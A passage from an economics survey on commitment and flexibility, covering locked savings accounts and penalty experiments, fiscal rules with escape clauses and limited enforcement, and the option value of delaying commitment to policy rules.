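With β = 0.8 and φ = 1, this person spends as if β were 0.9. The best minimum for the uniform example is 43.2, higher than the 42.3 that their behaviour alone would suggest, because a minimum also removes options that the person would have to make an effort to refuse. As φ grows, the person resists less, and the best minimum approaches the 44.4 of the original model. Amador and colleagues find that the ability to resist strengthens the case for a simple minimum, in the sense that their condition on G is more than sufficient.

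### Contracts and sellers

A locked account restricts the person without using any information about what happens later. Bond and Sigurdsson (2018) show in *Commitment Contracts* that a contract can sometimes do better by using still later selves, whose temptations the current self doesn't share.

Suppose a saver's boiler will break either this month or next. A savings contract allows an extra withdrawal this month, but anyone who makes one can withdraw the rest of the money next month on bad terms. If the boiler broke this month, next month's self will need little money and decline the offer. If the saver withdrew extra without needing to, next month's self will face a broken boiler and accept the bad terms. This month's self foresees this and makes the extra withdrawal only if the boiler has broken, so the contract gives both commitment and flexibility.

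The method requires a high need today to go together with a low value of money later. Bond and Sigurdsson call this preference reversal and describe conditions under which it arises naturally. The method doesn't work if each month's need is independent of the last, because next month's self then behaves the same way whether or not this month's need was real.

Banks and other firms that sell commitment devices also have to work out how strongly each customer is tempted. Galperti (2015), in *Commitment, Flexibility, and Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency*, finds that even a monopolist will give each customer the efficient amount of flexibility if it can observe this. If it can't, customers may buy a device meant for someone else. To keep others from choosing the device meant for the most tempted customers, the monopolist makes that device too inflexible. In an earlier draft, *Optimal Screening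 of Time Inconsistency* (2013), Galperti found that the seller may also add options to the device for less tempted customers that none of them will use, because these can put off more tempted customers, who expect that they would use them. The people who most need a good commitment device may therefore find the available ones too rigid, even if they know exactly how tempted they are.

### A locked account in the Philippines

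Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested the demand for a locked savings account with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank on the island of Mindanao. They randomly assigned half of its clients to be offered the account, a quarter to be visited and encouraged to save in their existing accounts, and a quarter to receive neither. The results cover the 1,777 clients who completed a survey beforehand.

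The account paid 4 per cent interest, the same as an ordinary savings account, and differed only in restricting withdrawals. Clients chose either a date or a target amount and could not withdraw until they reached it. The bank allowed exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but required a hospital bill, a death certificate or official papers as proof. The account thus worked as a contingent rule for these shocks, which others can verify. After six months, no client had used an exception.

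Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account. Most chose a date, but 62 chose a target amount, which Ashraf and colleagues consider the stronger commitment because deposits stay locked until the client adds enough to reach the target. Nearly half were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a local fiesta. The bank also sold locked coin boxes for use at home and kept the keys, and 167 of the 202 clients bought one.

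After twelve months, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group, an increase of 81 percentage points relative to their initial savings. The 411 pesos is an average over everyone assigned to the offer, including those who refused it or never received it. If the whole effect came from the 202 people who opened accounts, they saved an average of about 1,700 pesos more each.

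The restriction may not have caused all of this. Clients wrote down a purpose for the money, and Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that setting a goal may itself have encouraged saving. The figure also covers only money at the bank, so it doesn't show how much clients moved from elsewhere.

Ashraf and colleagues also tested whether present bias was linked to opening the account. Their survey included hypothetical choices between sooner and later sums, like those in Casari's experiment. Women who were more patient when both dates were far off than when one was near were significantly more likely to open the account. The effect for men was similar but not significant. This supports the theory that some people know about their temptation and want protection from it, since noisy or careless answers would not predict who opens a locked account.

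A commitment can also work when it isn't binding. Ashraf and colleagues describe an American programme, Save More Tomorrow, in which workers agree to put part of their future pay rises into their pensions and can change their minds at any time. Participants' savings rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of income over 40 months. Since workers chose whether to join, some of the increase may be due to the kind of people who joined rather than to the programme.

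### How much illiquidity people choose

The Philippine experiment offered clients one kind of restriction on withdrawals, which they could accept or decline. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?*, varied how strict the restriction was. Participants divided money between an account that allowed withdrawals at any time and a commitment account. The researchers randomly assigned each participant's commitment account a 10 per cent penalty for early withdrawal, a 20 per cent penalty, or a complete ban. In the design that Beshears and colleagues presented in 2012, the experiment lasted a year, participants chose their own goal date, and both accounts paid 22 per cent interest.

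When the two accounts paid the same interest, higher penalties on the commitment account attracted more deposits, and the account with a complete ban attracted the most. A person without present bias has no reason to use the commitment account at the same rate, and a higher penalty should make it even less attractive to them. In an earlier version, *Self Control and Commitment*, Beshears and colleagues show that people who know about their present bias would deposit more as the penalty rises, even if they face private shocks to their needs from a broad class of distributions. The ideal device of Amador and colleagues also completely bans spending part of the money.

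The relationship between penalties and deposits flattened when the commitment account paid more interest. Beshears and colleagues conclude that the extra interest also attracted people with no present bias and people unaware of their own, both of whom would prefer a lower penalty. Even so, a higher penalty never reduced deposits in any of their treatments. The 22 per cent interest rate was much higher than banks pay and made waiting unusually rewarding, so we can learn little about ordinary saving from the amounts deposited. The comparison between penalties is more informative because the researchers assigned them at random.

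These results do not show that a complete ban is best for the people who choose it, because someone who underestimates the chance of an emergency will also find it attractive. Ambrus and Egorov's case for a penalty depends on the rare occasions when a person really needs the money, which a participant may not think much about when opening an account.

### Why most people buy no commitment

Although the account was free, 72 per cent of the clients offered it in the Philippines turned it down. Some may have had no use for it, and others may already have had another way to commit themselves to saving. Ashraf and colleagues mention savings groups in developing countries, in which members pay into a common pot and take turns receiving it, and mortgages and excess tax withholding in richer countries.

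The gains may also be too small to notice. In the uniform example, the best minimum improves on free choice by 0.25 per cent of the whole sum when β = 0.8, and by only 0.03 per cent when β = 0.9. Any fee or inconvenience that outweighs that gain will deter even a buyer who fully understands the problem. A fee of 2 per cent would deter everyone with β much above 0.6. In Casari's experiment, a fee of similar size put off most of the people who would have accepted a free commitment.

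People who don't recognise their own temptation see no gain in committing, and those who recognise only part of it may buy the wrong device. John's *When Commitment Fails* studies a savings product in the Philippines that required regular deposits and let clients choose their own penalty for missing them. On average the product raised savings about three times as much as an account that only restricted withdrawals. But many clients missed their deposits and paid the penalty. According to John, they had overestimated their self-control and chosen penalties too low to change their behaviour. These clients would have been better off without the product.

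John also found that people who showed signs of awareness of their present bias were less likely to buy the product, and less likely to default if they did. This seems to contradict the finding of Ashraf and colleagues, but the products differ. A locked account can't fail once the money is inside, whereas a plan with penalties requires the client to resist temptation again at every deposit. People who know how strongly they are tempted have good reason to avoid a plan they expect to break.

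In the uniform example, misjudging one's own temptation does much less harm if the rule is a hard minimum. Someone whose β is 0.6 but who believes it is 0.8 will lock away 44.4 instead of 48.3 and lose 1.12 per cent instead of 0.96, compared with 3.11 per cent under free choice. Someone with no temptation who locks away 44.4 by mistake loses only about 0.04 per cent. The losses are this small only if needs stay within the range the saver expected, and locking money away would do far more harm if a need were well above 1.5.

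## Budget rules when shocks persist and penalties are limited

A minimum level of saving for a household corresponds to a deficit limit for a government. Halac and Yared (2022) report in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* that 92 countries had fiscal rules in 2015, up from seven in 1990. The savings model of Amador and colleagues applies to such rules if governments put too much weight on present spending. A party that may soon lose office has this bias, because it values spending most while it controls where the money goes. β is then the probability that the party will still be in power later.

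The savings model fits governments less well in two other respects. It assumes that a saver's need in one period does not predict their need in the next, but a recession or a war can raise a government's needs for years. It also assumes that the saver cannot withdraw money from a locked account, but a government can ignore its own limit.

### Needs that last

Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, study a government whose need for spending is either low or high in each period. Only the government can see this need, and like the saver, it is tempted to overspend once the time comes. It may therefore claim that its need is high when it is low, so that the rule lets it borrow more.

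If needs are independent from year to year, there is no gain from trying to deter false claims of high need by attaching bad terms to the next year's budget. Those terms would do as much expected harm to a government that told the truth as to one that lied. The best rule therefore does not depend on past behaviour, and a later government that could rewrite it before learning its own need would keep it.

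If needs persist, the threat of too loose a borrowing limit next year can deter a government from exaggerating its need this year. A government that falsely claims a high need will probably have a low need again next year, and extra room to borrow does the most harm when need is low. A government that truthfully claims a high need will probably still have one next year, so it will lose little. The threat works because today's government wants next year's budget to be the one society would choose and does not share next year's government's temptation to borrow too much.

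In Halac and Yared's three-period example, needs are 2 or 3, the discount factor is 0.9 and β is 0.6. The two needs are so close that the best rule sets the same savings rate for the middle period whichever need occurs then. If each need has a 70 per cent chance of lasting into the next period, the rates are those below, as percentages of the government's remaining resources.

| Need in the first period | Rule rewritten each period | Rule fixed at the outset, if the need just before was high | Rule fixed at the outset, if the need just before was low |
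|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48.6 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| High | 46.2 | 45.6 | 44.7 |

After a high need, the rule fixed at the outset requires less saving than is best at that point. Lowering the requirement from 46.2 to 45.6 per cent does roughly eight times as much harm to a government that lied about its need as to one that told the truth. The rule requires even less saving if the need just before it began was low, because the first government is then more likely to have a low need and a reason to lie.

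The loose terms serve no further purpose once the first period is over, so a government that could rewrite the rule would return to 46.2 per cent, much as Woodford's central bank would like to drop its promise after firms have set their prices. But the gain at stake is small. If need was high just before the first period, the threat raises the first-period saving of a low-need government only from 61.8 to 62.0 per cent. Halac and Yared also find little difference in welfare between the two rules in their longer simulations.

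Over an unlimited horizon, the model predicts that a high need loosens the limits for the next period and a low need restores full discipline. During a run of high needs, the limits alternate between looser and somewhat tighter. When this period's limits are already loose, a low-need government gains less by lying, so a milder threat about the next period is enough to deter it. Halac and Yared suggest two debt limits, one for normal times and a higher one for governments that invoke an escape clause. Both would depend on how long it has been since normal times.

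The loose periods can have serious long-run effects. If the interest rate matches society's discounting, a government whose rule is rewritten each period builds up assets without end as insurance against high needs, whereas under a rule fixed at the outset, debt may rise until almost nothing is left for public spending. In one pair of simulations, this rise in debt happens with β = 0.3 but not with β = 0.1. A less biased government (higher β) cares more about the future, so threats of later laxness deter it better and the best rule relies on them more.

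When shocks persist, it therefore matters when a rule is written. During a run of high needs, a rule written before the run still includes the loose terms that deterred earlier lies, while a rule written now starts without them. Their terms become identical after the next low need. If high needs have a 70 per cent chance of lasting another period, a run continues for 3.3 periods on average, and any extra debt from the loose years remains afterwards. The earlier rule is better when judged from the start, but only if later governments can't rewrite it. Halac and Yared show that the threat of abandoning fiscal rules for good can prevent breaches if society is patient enough.

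### Paying to check the excuse

In the models so far, nobody could check the government's need. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus flexibility with costly verification*, let the principal find out what the agent knows at a cost. They find that if this cost is low enough, the best arrangement is a cap with an escape clause. The agent may choose anything up to the cap, and an agent whom the cap constrains severely enough can ask for a check and then receive the efficient action.

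The company budget example shows how much such a clause can help. With a bias of 0.25, head office's best cap was 0.75, for an expected loss of 0.042. Suppose head office can check a manager's need at a cost of 0.04, in the same units as the loss. Its best rule is then to set a cap of 0.2, which every manager will use in full, and to grant the true need to any manager whom a check shows to need more than 0.4. The expected loss, including the cost of checks, falls to 0.029. The cap can be this low because it no longer has to cover managers with large needs.

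In this example the clause is worth having if a check costs less than 0.0625, the amount head office would lose by letting the manager choose freely. The wasteful procedures that Amador and Bagwell considered add nothing here because they use up resources without revealing the need. Lohmann's override cost also reveals nothing about the shock.

Head office also has to keep its word about the checks. A manager who needs 0.3 prefers it to 0.2, and once the check is complete, head office prefers to grant it. If managers expect this, everyone who needs more than 0.2 will ask for a check, and the loss rises to 0.035. Halac and Yared find that a cap with an escape clause is always best for a principal who can't commit to inefficient actions after a check. When checks are expensive, a principal who can commit may do better by requiring them only for intermediate actions and letting the agent choose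 low or high actions without one.

### When the harshest penalty is bounded

In Halac and Yared's 2022 model, the government can borrow any amount, and society can restrain it only with penalties, which have an upper limit and hurt society as well as the government. In the European Union, a country that breaks a fiscal limit faces the Excessive Deficit Procedure, which can require costly budget adjustments and lead to sanctions. Lenders may also punish it. Halac and Yared cite an estimate that EU countries in breach pay 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more to borrow.

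They prove that, under general conditions, society should impose either no penalty or the largest one available. Intermediate penalties harm society, which does better to threaten the largest penalty so that as many governments as possible comply. If the distribution of spending needs meets a further condition, the best rule is a deficit limit with the maximum penalty for any breach. If penalties are weak, governments with the highest needs may break the limit and accept the penalty.

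Suppose, as in the savings example, that β is 0.8 and needs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The best minimum there was to save 44.4 out of 100. A government with a need of 1.5 would prefer to save 34.8, and it will keep to 44.4 only if the penalty is at least as bad as losing 5.4 per cent of its savings. If the worst available penalty is as bad as losing 2 per cent, society has to lower the minimum to 40.6 for every government to respect it. Society could instead keep a stricter minimum and let some governments break it, but with these needs, lowering the minimum is better.

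A rule that some governments will break can be best only if penalties are weak and very high needs are rare. Near the top of the range, the frequency of needs has to fall faster than the threshold rate given for the savings model, which was 6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the need when β is 0.8. Society then gains more from disciplining the many governments with moderate needs than it loses from penalising the few with extreme ones. If every government respects the limit, the highest possible need determines it, so greater uncertainty, meaning a wider range of needs, calls for a looser limit. If some breaches are worth accepting, a wider range can call for a tighter limit. Moderately high needs become less common and the still higher ones added are rare, so society loses less by penalising a few more governments with high needs.

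Harsher penalties reduce the number of breaches and let society tighten the limit. Halac and Yared therefore recommend that countries tighten their limits when they improve enforcement, for example by setting up an independent fiscal council.

### How often governments comply

Governments comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time, according to 2018 research from the International Monetary Fund that Halac and Yared cite. Breaches are more common where legal and political institutions are weak, where limits are strict, and after bad budget shocks. Halac and Yared's model predicts breaches when enforcement is weak and needs are high, but so would any theory in which governments obey rules when it is convenient.

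The number of breaches is harder to reconcile with a well-designed rule. Suppose needs start near zero and follow an exponential distribution, which meets Halac and Yared's condition. Under the best rule, governments then break the limit less than one time in seven for any β, and less than one time in twenty if β is 0.5. Other distributions allow more breaches, but a breach rate of one-half suggests that many countries set limits stricter than their penalties can support. The one-half estimate predates the heavy borrowing of the pandemic.

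Some governments stop following budget rules, as France and Germany did in 2003 without using a formal escape clause. Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, and the next administration continued to ignore it. In Halac and Yared's model of a rule that no outsider enforces, the penalty for a breach is temporary overspending by later governments, and the limit returns once borrowing is high enough. Chile's experience matches the overspending, but it doesn't show that anyone intended it as a penalty.

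### Rules for officials who may ignore them

In the models so far, everyone knows how strongly the government is tempted. In *Rules without Commitment*, Dovis and Kirpalani (2019) assume that neither the public nor the authority that writes the rules knows whether a policymaker always follows rules or is an opportunist who follows them only when it is advantageous. Both judge which type it is from past behaviour, and the policymaker's reputation is the probability they give to the rule-following type.

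Uncertainty about whether a policymaker is a rule-follower or an opportunist can be useful. In the inflation example with K = 1, a = 2 and no shocks, the expected loss is 1.2 if the policymaker's reputation is 50 per cent and the rule is zero inflation. If everyone learned the type in advance, the loss would be 1 with a rule-follower and 1.5 with an opportunist, or 1.25 on average. Uncertainty lowers the expected loss here because extra trust reduces expected inflation most when there is little trust to begin with.

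An opportunist soon breaks a strict rule and so reveals himself, but if the rule is loose enough that even an opportunist will keep it, people remain unsure whether the policymaker is one. Suppose the policymaker serves for two years and everyone gives the second year a weight of 0.25.

| Reputation | Lowest inflation rule an opportunist will keep | Two-year loss under that rule | Two-year loss under a zero-inflation rule |
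|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 1.59 | 1.79 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 1.37 | 1.51 |
| 95% | 0.11 | 1.28 | 1.27 |

With a reputation of 10 per cent, the public expects average inflation of 0.43 under the zero-inflation rule, because it assumes the policymaker will probably break the rule. A rule of 0.34 is believable and leads to lower inflation. The strict rule is better only when the policymaker has a very good reputation. Dovis and Kirpalani apply this to bank bailouts. Regulators arguably had a poor reputation after the rescues of 2008, so in the model, the better rule would have allowed partial bailouts. The Dodd-Frank Act in the United States instead imposed very strict rules against bailouts.

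The case for lenient rules depends on several assumptions. If the relationship never ends and the public can coordinate on the most effective punishments, the strict rule is best at any reputation above zero. Dovis and Kirpalani also find that policymakers reveal their type at every level of reputation if they differ in what they want rather than in whether they can commit.

The authority that writes the rules also has a time-inconsistency problem. For some levels of reputation, it would like to promise a strict rule for next year, because an opportunist then has more reason to behave now and keep the public's trust, which can be exploited next year by breaking the strict rule. When next year arrives, the authority prefers a lenient rule that keeps the policymaker's type hidden. An authority that fixes every rule at the outset therefore chooses differently from one that writes a new rule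 each year, even though the model has no economic shocks.

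## The value of waiting before committing

The authorities in the budget models have a rule in force from the first year, whether they fix every rule at the outset or write a new one each year. A planner may instead start with no binding rule and be free to adopt one later. Economists first worked out when to wait by studying irreversible choices, such as building on wild land.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

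Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed irreversible damage to the environment, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. In Fisher's (1997) short version of the argument, from *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, a landowner can develop a tract this period or next but can't restore it afterwards. The owner learns only next period how much each use is worth, so only an owner who waits can use that information. Option value is the value of keeping a decision open until more is known. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, overlooked option value by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages.

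A binding rule can be just as hard to undo. Suppose a rule would be worth 10 to a planner in one state of the world and −6 in another. The two states are equally likely, and the planner will learn next year which is the true one. Committing now has an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2. A planner who waits will adopt the rule only in the good state, so waiting has an expected value of 5 minus any loss from the delay. Waiting is therefore better unless that loss is more than 3. A planner who thought the choice was now or never would commit, because 2 is positive.

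In general, if v is the worth of the rule, then

option value = E[max(v, 0)] − max(E[v], 0),

where E means the average over the possible states. Here that is 5 − 2 = 3. Option value is never negative, because a planner who has learned v can still do what they would have done without learning it.

Economists also use the term for a slightly different quantity. In their 1994 book on investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck define it as the gain from being able to postpone a decision instead of having to decide now. If delay costs 2 in the example, waiting is worth 3 and committing now is worth 2, so their option value is 1. Fisher argues that the two definitions are equivalent, but they give the same number only when the planner would hold back this year even without expecting any news. The rest of this section uses the earlier definition, under which option value is the 3 that the planner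 compares with the cost of delay.

### The bad-news principle

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, used the same reasoning to explain why firms sometimes stop investing so abruptly. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a firm should make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay exceeds

(probability that news will reveal a mistake) × (average size of the mistake).

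For the rule above, this is ½ × 6 = 3. The good state's payoff of 10 doesn't affect the result, because a planner who waits can still adopt the rule after good news. If the good state were worth 100, then before subtracting any loss from delay, waiting would be worth 50 and committing now would be worth 47, so the gain from waiting would still be 3. If the bad state were worth −20 instead of −6, the gain would be 10. Economists call this the bad-news principle, because the gain depends only on the bad state.

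The average value of a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether to adopt it now. If delay lowers the payoff by 2.5, the planner should wait before adopting a rule worth 100 or −6, although its average value is 47, because waiting avoids an expected loss of 3. But the planner should commit at once to a rule worth 3 or −1, with an average value of 1, because waiting would avoid an expected loss of only 0.5.

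The principle holds only if the loss from delay stays the same. A rule worth 100 in the good state would probably also bring large benefits during the year the planner spends waiting, so the good outcomes matter because they increase that loss.

For waiting to be worthwhile, it also has to bring news. Bernanke notes that uncertainty has no effect on the decision if nothing will reduce it soon. He illustrates this with an investor whose beliefs are like an urn of white and black marbles. The share of white marbles is the investor's estimate of how often things go well, and each new observation adds a white marble if things went well or a black one if they went badly. Suppose the planner's rule is worth 10 when things go well and −6 when they go badly, and half of the marbles are white. With two marbles, one more observation changes the estimate to two-thirds or one-third, and the rule's average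 value to 4.67 or −0.67. Waiting lets the planner reject the rule in the second case, which gains ½ × 0.67 = 0.33 before subtracting any loss from the delay. With twenty marbles, the rule's average value becomes 2.38 or 1.62. The planner would adopt the rule in either case, so it isn't worth waiting for one more observation.

If the planner can commit by degrees and tighten the rule later, Bernanke's condition applies to each degree separately. Suppose each extra degree of strictness yields 2 this year. From next year on, a degree added at strictness k is worth 10 − k in the good state and −2 − k in the bad one. A planner who ignores the chance to wait sets the strictness at 6, where the average gain from another degree is zero. A planner who takes it into account stops at 2, where the expected loss from the bad state, ½ × (2 + k), equals the 2 lost by waiting. If the news is good, this planner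 can then raise the strictness to 10.

### A regulator who might refuse to rescue banks

Haubrich and Ritter (1992), in *Commitment as Irreversible Investment*, apply this reasoning to policy rules. They point out that most models of rules and discretion let the government choose between the two only once, at the start. Taken literally, these models imply that the United States settled its monetary policy when it founded the Federal Reserve, or even at the Constitutional Convention. In practice, a government that hasn't committed can still do so later.

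Their simplest example is a bank regulator who can rescue failing banks or commit to never rescuing them. In normal times, toughness is worth 6.2 and leniency 4.2. In a crisis, toughness is worth 0 and leniency is still worth 4.2. Each of the two years is equally likely to be normal or a crisis, but the regulator already knows that the first is normal.

| Choice in the first year | First year | Second year, on average | Total |
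|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to toughness | 6.2 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| Leniency in both years | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Leniency now, with a choice next year | 4.2 | 5.2 | 9.4 |

If the regulator had to choose once and for all, commitment would be best. If the regulator can choose again next year, waiting is slightly better. Waiting means a loss of 2 this year but prevents a loss of 4.2 if there is a crisis, which has a probability of one-half. Haubrich and Ritter suspect that this is why opponents of rules talk so much about the worst outcomes. The example leaves out the behaviour of the banks, which might take fewer risks if they knew nobody would rescue them.

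### When to adopt a zero-inflation rule

*Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) includes the public's response by using the loss function from the inflation-bias example, (π − πᵉ − K + u)² + aπ². Each year, the government sees the shock u and either commits permanently to zero inflation or continues with discretion for another year. The public sees this decision, but not the shock, before it forms its expectations. Since the government finds discretion equally attractive after a large slump and a large boom, people can infer the shock's size from the decision but not its direction. They therefore expect inflation of K/a under discretion, as before.

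Let L_R(u) be this year's loss under the rule and L_D(u) the loss under discretion. If the government commits, its total loss from now on is

R(u) = L_R(u) + q × (average of R next year),

where q is the discount factor. If it is still free to choose, its total loss is

F(u) = the smaller of R(u) and L_D(u) + q × (average of F next year).

The models with a single choice either use the average of R next year in both cases or assume discretion forever. Here a government that chooses discretion this year can choose again next year.

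One year of discretion increases this year's loss by

L_D(u) − L_R(u) = K²/a − u²/(1 + a).

Let X be the amount by which the government expects to be better off next year if it has not yet committed. It should commit only if K²/a − u²/(1 + a) is greater than qX. The first term is the harm from the inflation bias, the second is the benefit of responding to the shock, and the difference is the extra loss from not committing this year. A government that is still free next year will gain nothing from its freedom if it then commits, and will gain qX minus that year's extra loss if it does not. X is the average of these gains.

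Haubrich and Ritter set K = 1, a = 2 and q = 0.95, and draw the shocks from an approximately standard normal distribution. The extra loss from a year of discretion is then 0.5 − u²/3, where u is the shock, and the option of committing later is worth about 0.15. They find that the government commits only if the shock is between −1.02 and 1.02. (They considered only shocks at intervals of 0.03, and the exact limits are about ±1.03.) Discretion has the lower loss this year only if the shock is larger than about 1.22 in either direction. For shocks between about 1.03 and 1.22 in size, the rule would do better this year and on average in later years, but the government still does best to wait.

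Discretion is the better choice 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent if the government looked only at this year's loss. If the government had to choose permanently between the rule and discretion, it would choose the rule after any shock smaller than about 3.3, which covers almost every year.

The delay is usually short, however. On average, the government postpones the rule by less than half a year, and the probability that it will go five years without committing is 0.301⁵, or about 0.25 per cent. Patience makes little difference. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.95, the government commits after shocks of up to about 1.14.

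Greater uncertainty lengthens the delay. If the variance of the shocks rises by 10 per cent, the range in which the government commits shrinks to ±0.957. Shocks also fall outside a given range more often, so the government commits in only 64.6 per cent of years, and the probability of a five-year delay rises to 0.55 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on how much better the rule is on average. Haubrich and Ritter (1992) used shocks spread evenly over a range of unemployment rates, which gave an expected loss per period of 2.61 under the rule and 2.68 under discretion. With these losses, the government preferred to wait after 22 of the 41 possible shocks. If there are eight periods a year, to match the Federal Reserve's policy meetings, the chance of going a whole year without committing is still below 1 per cent.

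Waiting serves a different purpose here than in the land example. The government waits to avoid the rule during this year's large shock and to stay free to do the same next year. It learns nothing about whether the rule is a good one, because shocks in different years are independent, so it should commit as soon as a calm year arrives. The best time to adopt the timeless rule was likewise when output was close to normal. Haubrich and Ritter add that delays would be longer if large shocks persisted and discretion kept helping while they lasted.

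### Entering and leaving a rule

No government can commit irrevocably, as McCallum has stressed, but it can make a rule expensive to adopt and to abandon. Passing a constitutional amendment is hard and so is repealing one, while ordinary legislation is easier at both ends. Haubrich and Ritter therefore add a cost C of committing and a cost W of returning to discretion. Let Y be the extra loss that the government expects next year if it enters that year without a rule. It now commits if

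K²/a − u²/(1 + a) + qY > C,

and abandons the rule if the left-hand side is below −W.

With C = W = 1 and the other values as before, a government with discretion commits after shocks smaller than about 0.93, and a government with a rule abandons it only after shocks larger than about 2.62. Without switching costs, both thresholds would be 1.22. After a shock between 0.93 and 2.62, which occurs in about a third of years, the government keeps its existing policy. Two governments with the same goals and economy can therefore follow different policies because their histories differ, an effect economists call hysteresis.

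A higher cost of committing lowers the commitment threshold, and if the cost is high enough the government never commits. Raising the cost of leaving mainly affects the threshold for leaving. It has little effect on the decision to commit, because a government that commits in a calm year is unlikely to want to leave for a long time.

With a one-shot escape clause, the government pays a cost to leave the rule and returns the following year for free. Under Haubrich and Ritter's assumptions, it must also pay to return, so it tolerates larger shocks before leaving and takes longer to come back.

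Haubrich and Ritter conclude that uncertainty favours whichever regime is in place, because each switch gives up the option of waiting. With independent shocks, however, it favours only discretion. If the variance rises by 10 per cent, the threshold for committing falls from 0.93 to 0.87, but the threshold for leaving also falls slightly, from 2.62 to 2.60. Larger shocks make the rule worse on average, which outweighs the added value of keeping it.

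The conclusion does hold in Ritter and Haubrich's *Commitment as Investment Under Uncertainty* (1996), where the shock drifts gradually instead of starting afresh each year. As the shock's variance rises, the threshold for committing falls and the threshold for abandoning the commitment rises. A policymaker near either threshold has more reason to wait, because the shock may soon drift back.

They also simulate how much of the next ten years a policymaker would spend under discretion, assuming that it commits when the shock is below 2 and leaves the rule when the shock is above 3.

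| Shock today | Policy today | Share of the next ten years under discretion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rule | 0.1% |
| 1 | Rule | 0.9% |
| 1.5 | Rule | 4% |
| 2.5 | Rule | about one-third |
| 2.5 | Discretion | about two-thirds |

The public's expectations therefore depend on history too. If inflation is zero under the rule and 10 per cent under discretion, people who see a shock of 2.5 will expect inflation to average about 3 per cent over the decade when the rule is in force and about 7 per cent when it is not. Expected inflation can also jump before policy changes, as the shock approaches the threshold for leaving the rule.

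Haubrich and Ritter offer the early 1980s as an example of hysteresis. The Federal Reserve turned to disinflation and money supply targets after inflation had reached nearly 9 per cent during 1978. It then continued disinflating until inflation was around 4 per cent in 1982, rather than stopping once inflation fell just below its earlier level. But a central bank with no switching costs might have done the same if it had decided that it wanted much lower inflation.

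The American gold standard is similarly ambiguous. The United States suspended it during the Civil War, and in 1875 passed a law to restore it by 1879. Haubrich and Ritter interpret this as a government leaving a rule and later returning to it, while the economists Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland interpret it as a single rule with an exception for wars and financial panics. Haubrich and Ritter acknowledge that the two interpretations are hard to tell apart, because a sufficiently detailed contingent rule can reproduce any sequence of switches.

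### When waiting is worth nothing, or worse

Waiting is valuable in these models only because the government may regret its commitment. If shocks never exceeded 1.22, the zero-inflation rule would have the lower loss in every year, and the government should adopt it at once. A better rule also reduces the value of waiting, because there are fewer situations in which the government would regret adopting it.

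Haubrich and Ritter (1992) argue that a government able to adopt the best contingent rule has no reason to wait. They are right if the government decides before it sees the year's shock, since the rule already contains every useful response to news. If it decides afterwards, it may prefer to delay. After a boom of 1, this year's loss is 0.17 under discretion and 0.33 under the best contingent rule, because the boom reduces the inflation that discretion would produce.

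They also find no value in waiting in the standard model of taxing savings, because the government never has reason to regret a promise not to take everything people have saved. It could have reason to regret the promise if something limits the tax rate under discretion and an emergency may require more revenue than the promise allows.

Haubrich and Ritter rule out reputation by assuming that the public ignores how the government used its discretion in the past. A government that could keep inflation low by protecting its reputation would lose less while waiting, so it would have more reason to delay committing.

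In their solutions, nobody else can gain by committing before the government does. Ritter and Haubrich describe a game between the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury in which this assumption fails. Without a shock, the Federal Reserve gets 2 and the Treasury 1 if both choose tight policies, and they get 0.5 and 1.5 if both choose easy ones. If their policies conflict, both get nothing, so whoever commits first can force the other to go along. A large shock makes easy policies better for both, which gives the Federal Reserve a reason to wait. But if it waits, the Treasury commits to an easy policy first, and no shock comes, the Federal Reserve will get 0.5 instead of 2.

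## The losses from committing too late

In Ritter and Haubrich's game, the Federal Reserve can lose by waiting because the Treasury may commit first. A landowner who waits before building does not face this risk, but waiting can hurt a planner who deals with other people. News may arrive that ends the chance to share a risk, or someone else may move first.

### News that ends insurance

Suppose one of two farmers will harvest 100 and the other nothing, depending on where the rain falls. Each is equally likely to get the harvest, and each values a harvest of x at √x. If they agree to share before they know the weather, each gets 50 for certain, which is worth √50, or about 7.07. If they wait until a forecast reveals who will get the harvest, that farmer has no reason to share. So before the forecast, each has an even chance of a value of 10 or 0, which averages 5. The total harvest is the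 same in both cases. Each farmer would give up as much as 25 of their 50 to prevent the forecast, since a certain harvest of 25 is also worth 5.

Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded. The news makes some people's claims valuable and other people's worthless, and nobody can insure against that after the news is out.

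An imperfect forecast does less damage. If it is right three times out of four, the farmers can still insure each other at odds that reflect it. The favoured farmer then gets 75 and the other 25, whatever the weather, and average utility before the forecast is 6.83. With a forecast that is right nine times out of ten, it is 6.32. Most of the loss therefore comes from going from a strong suspicion to certainty, and farmers who missed the best moment to sign can still get much of the benefit of insurance by signing while some doubt remains.

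News does no harm to farmers who have already signed, and it can help if people can act on it. Suppose that knowing the weather lets the lucky farmer plant more and raises the total harvest. Without an agreement, the forecast has to double the harvest to 200 before the farmers are as well off on average as they were with insurance and no forecast. If they sign first and the lucky farmer still chooses to plant more, both gain from any increase. Gaballo and Ordoñez study the same conflict for a whole economy in *The Two Faces of Information*. Public information helps people protect themselves by reacting to shocks, but it reduces the risks they can trade with each other. When trade is the better protection, even free and accurate public information makes society worse off.

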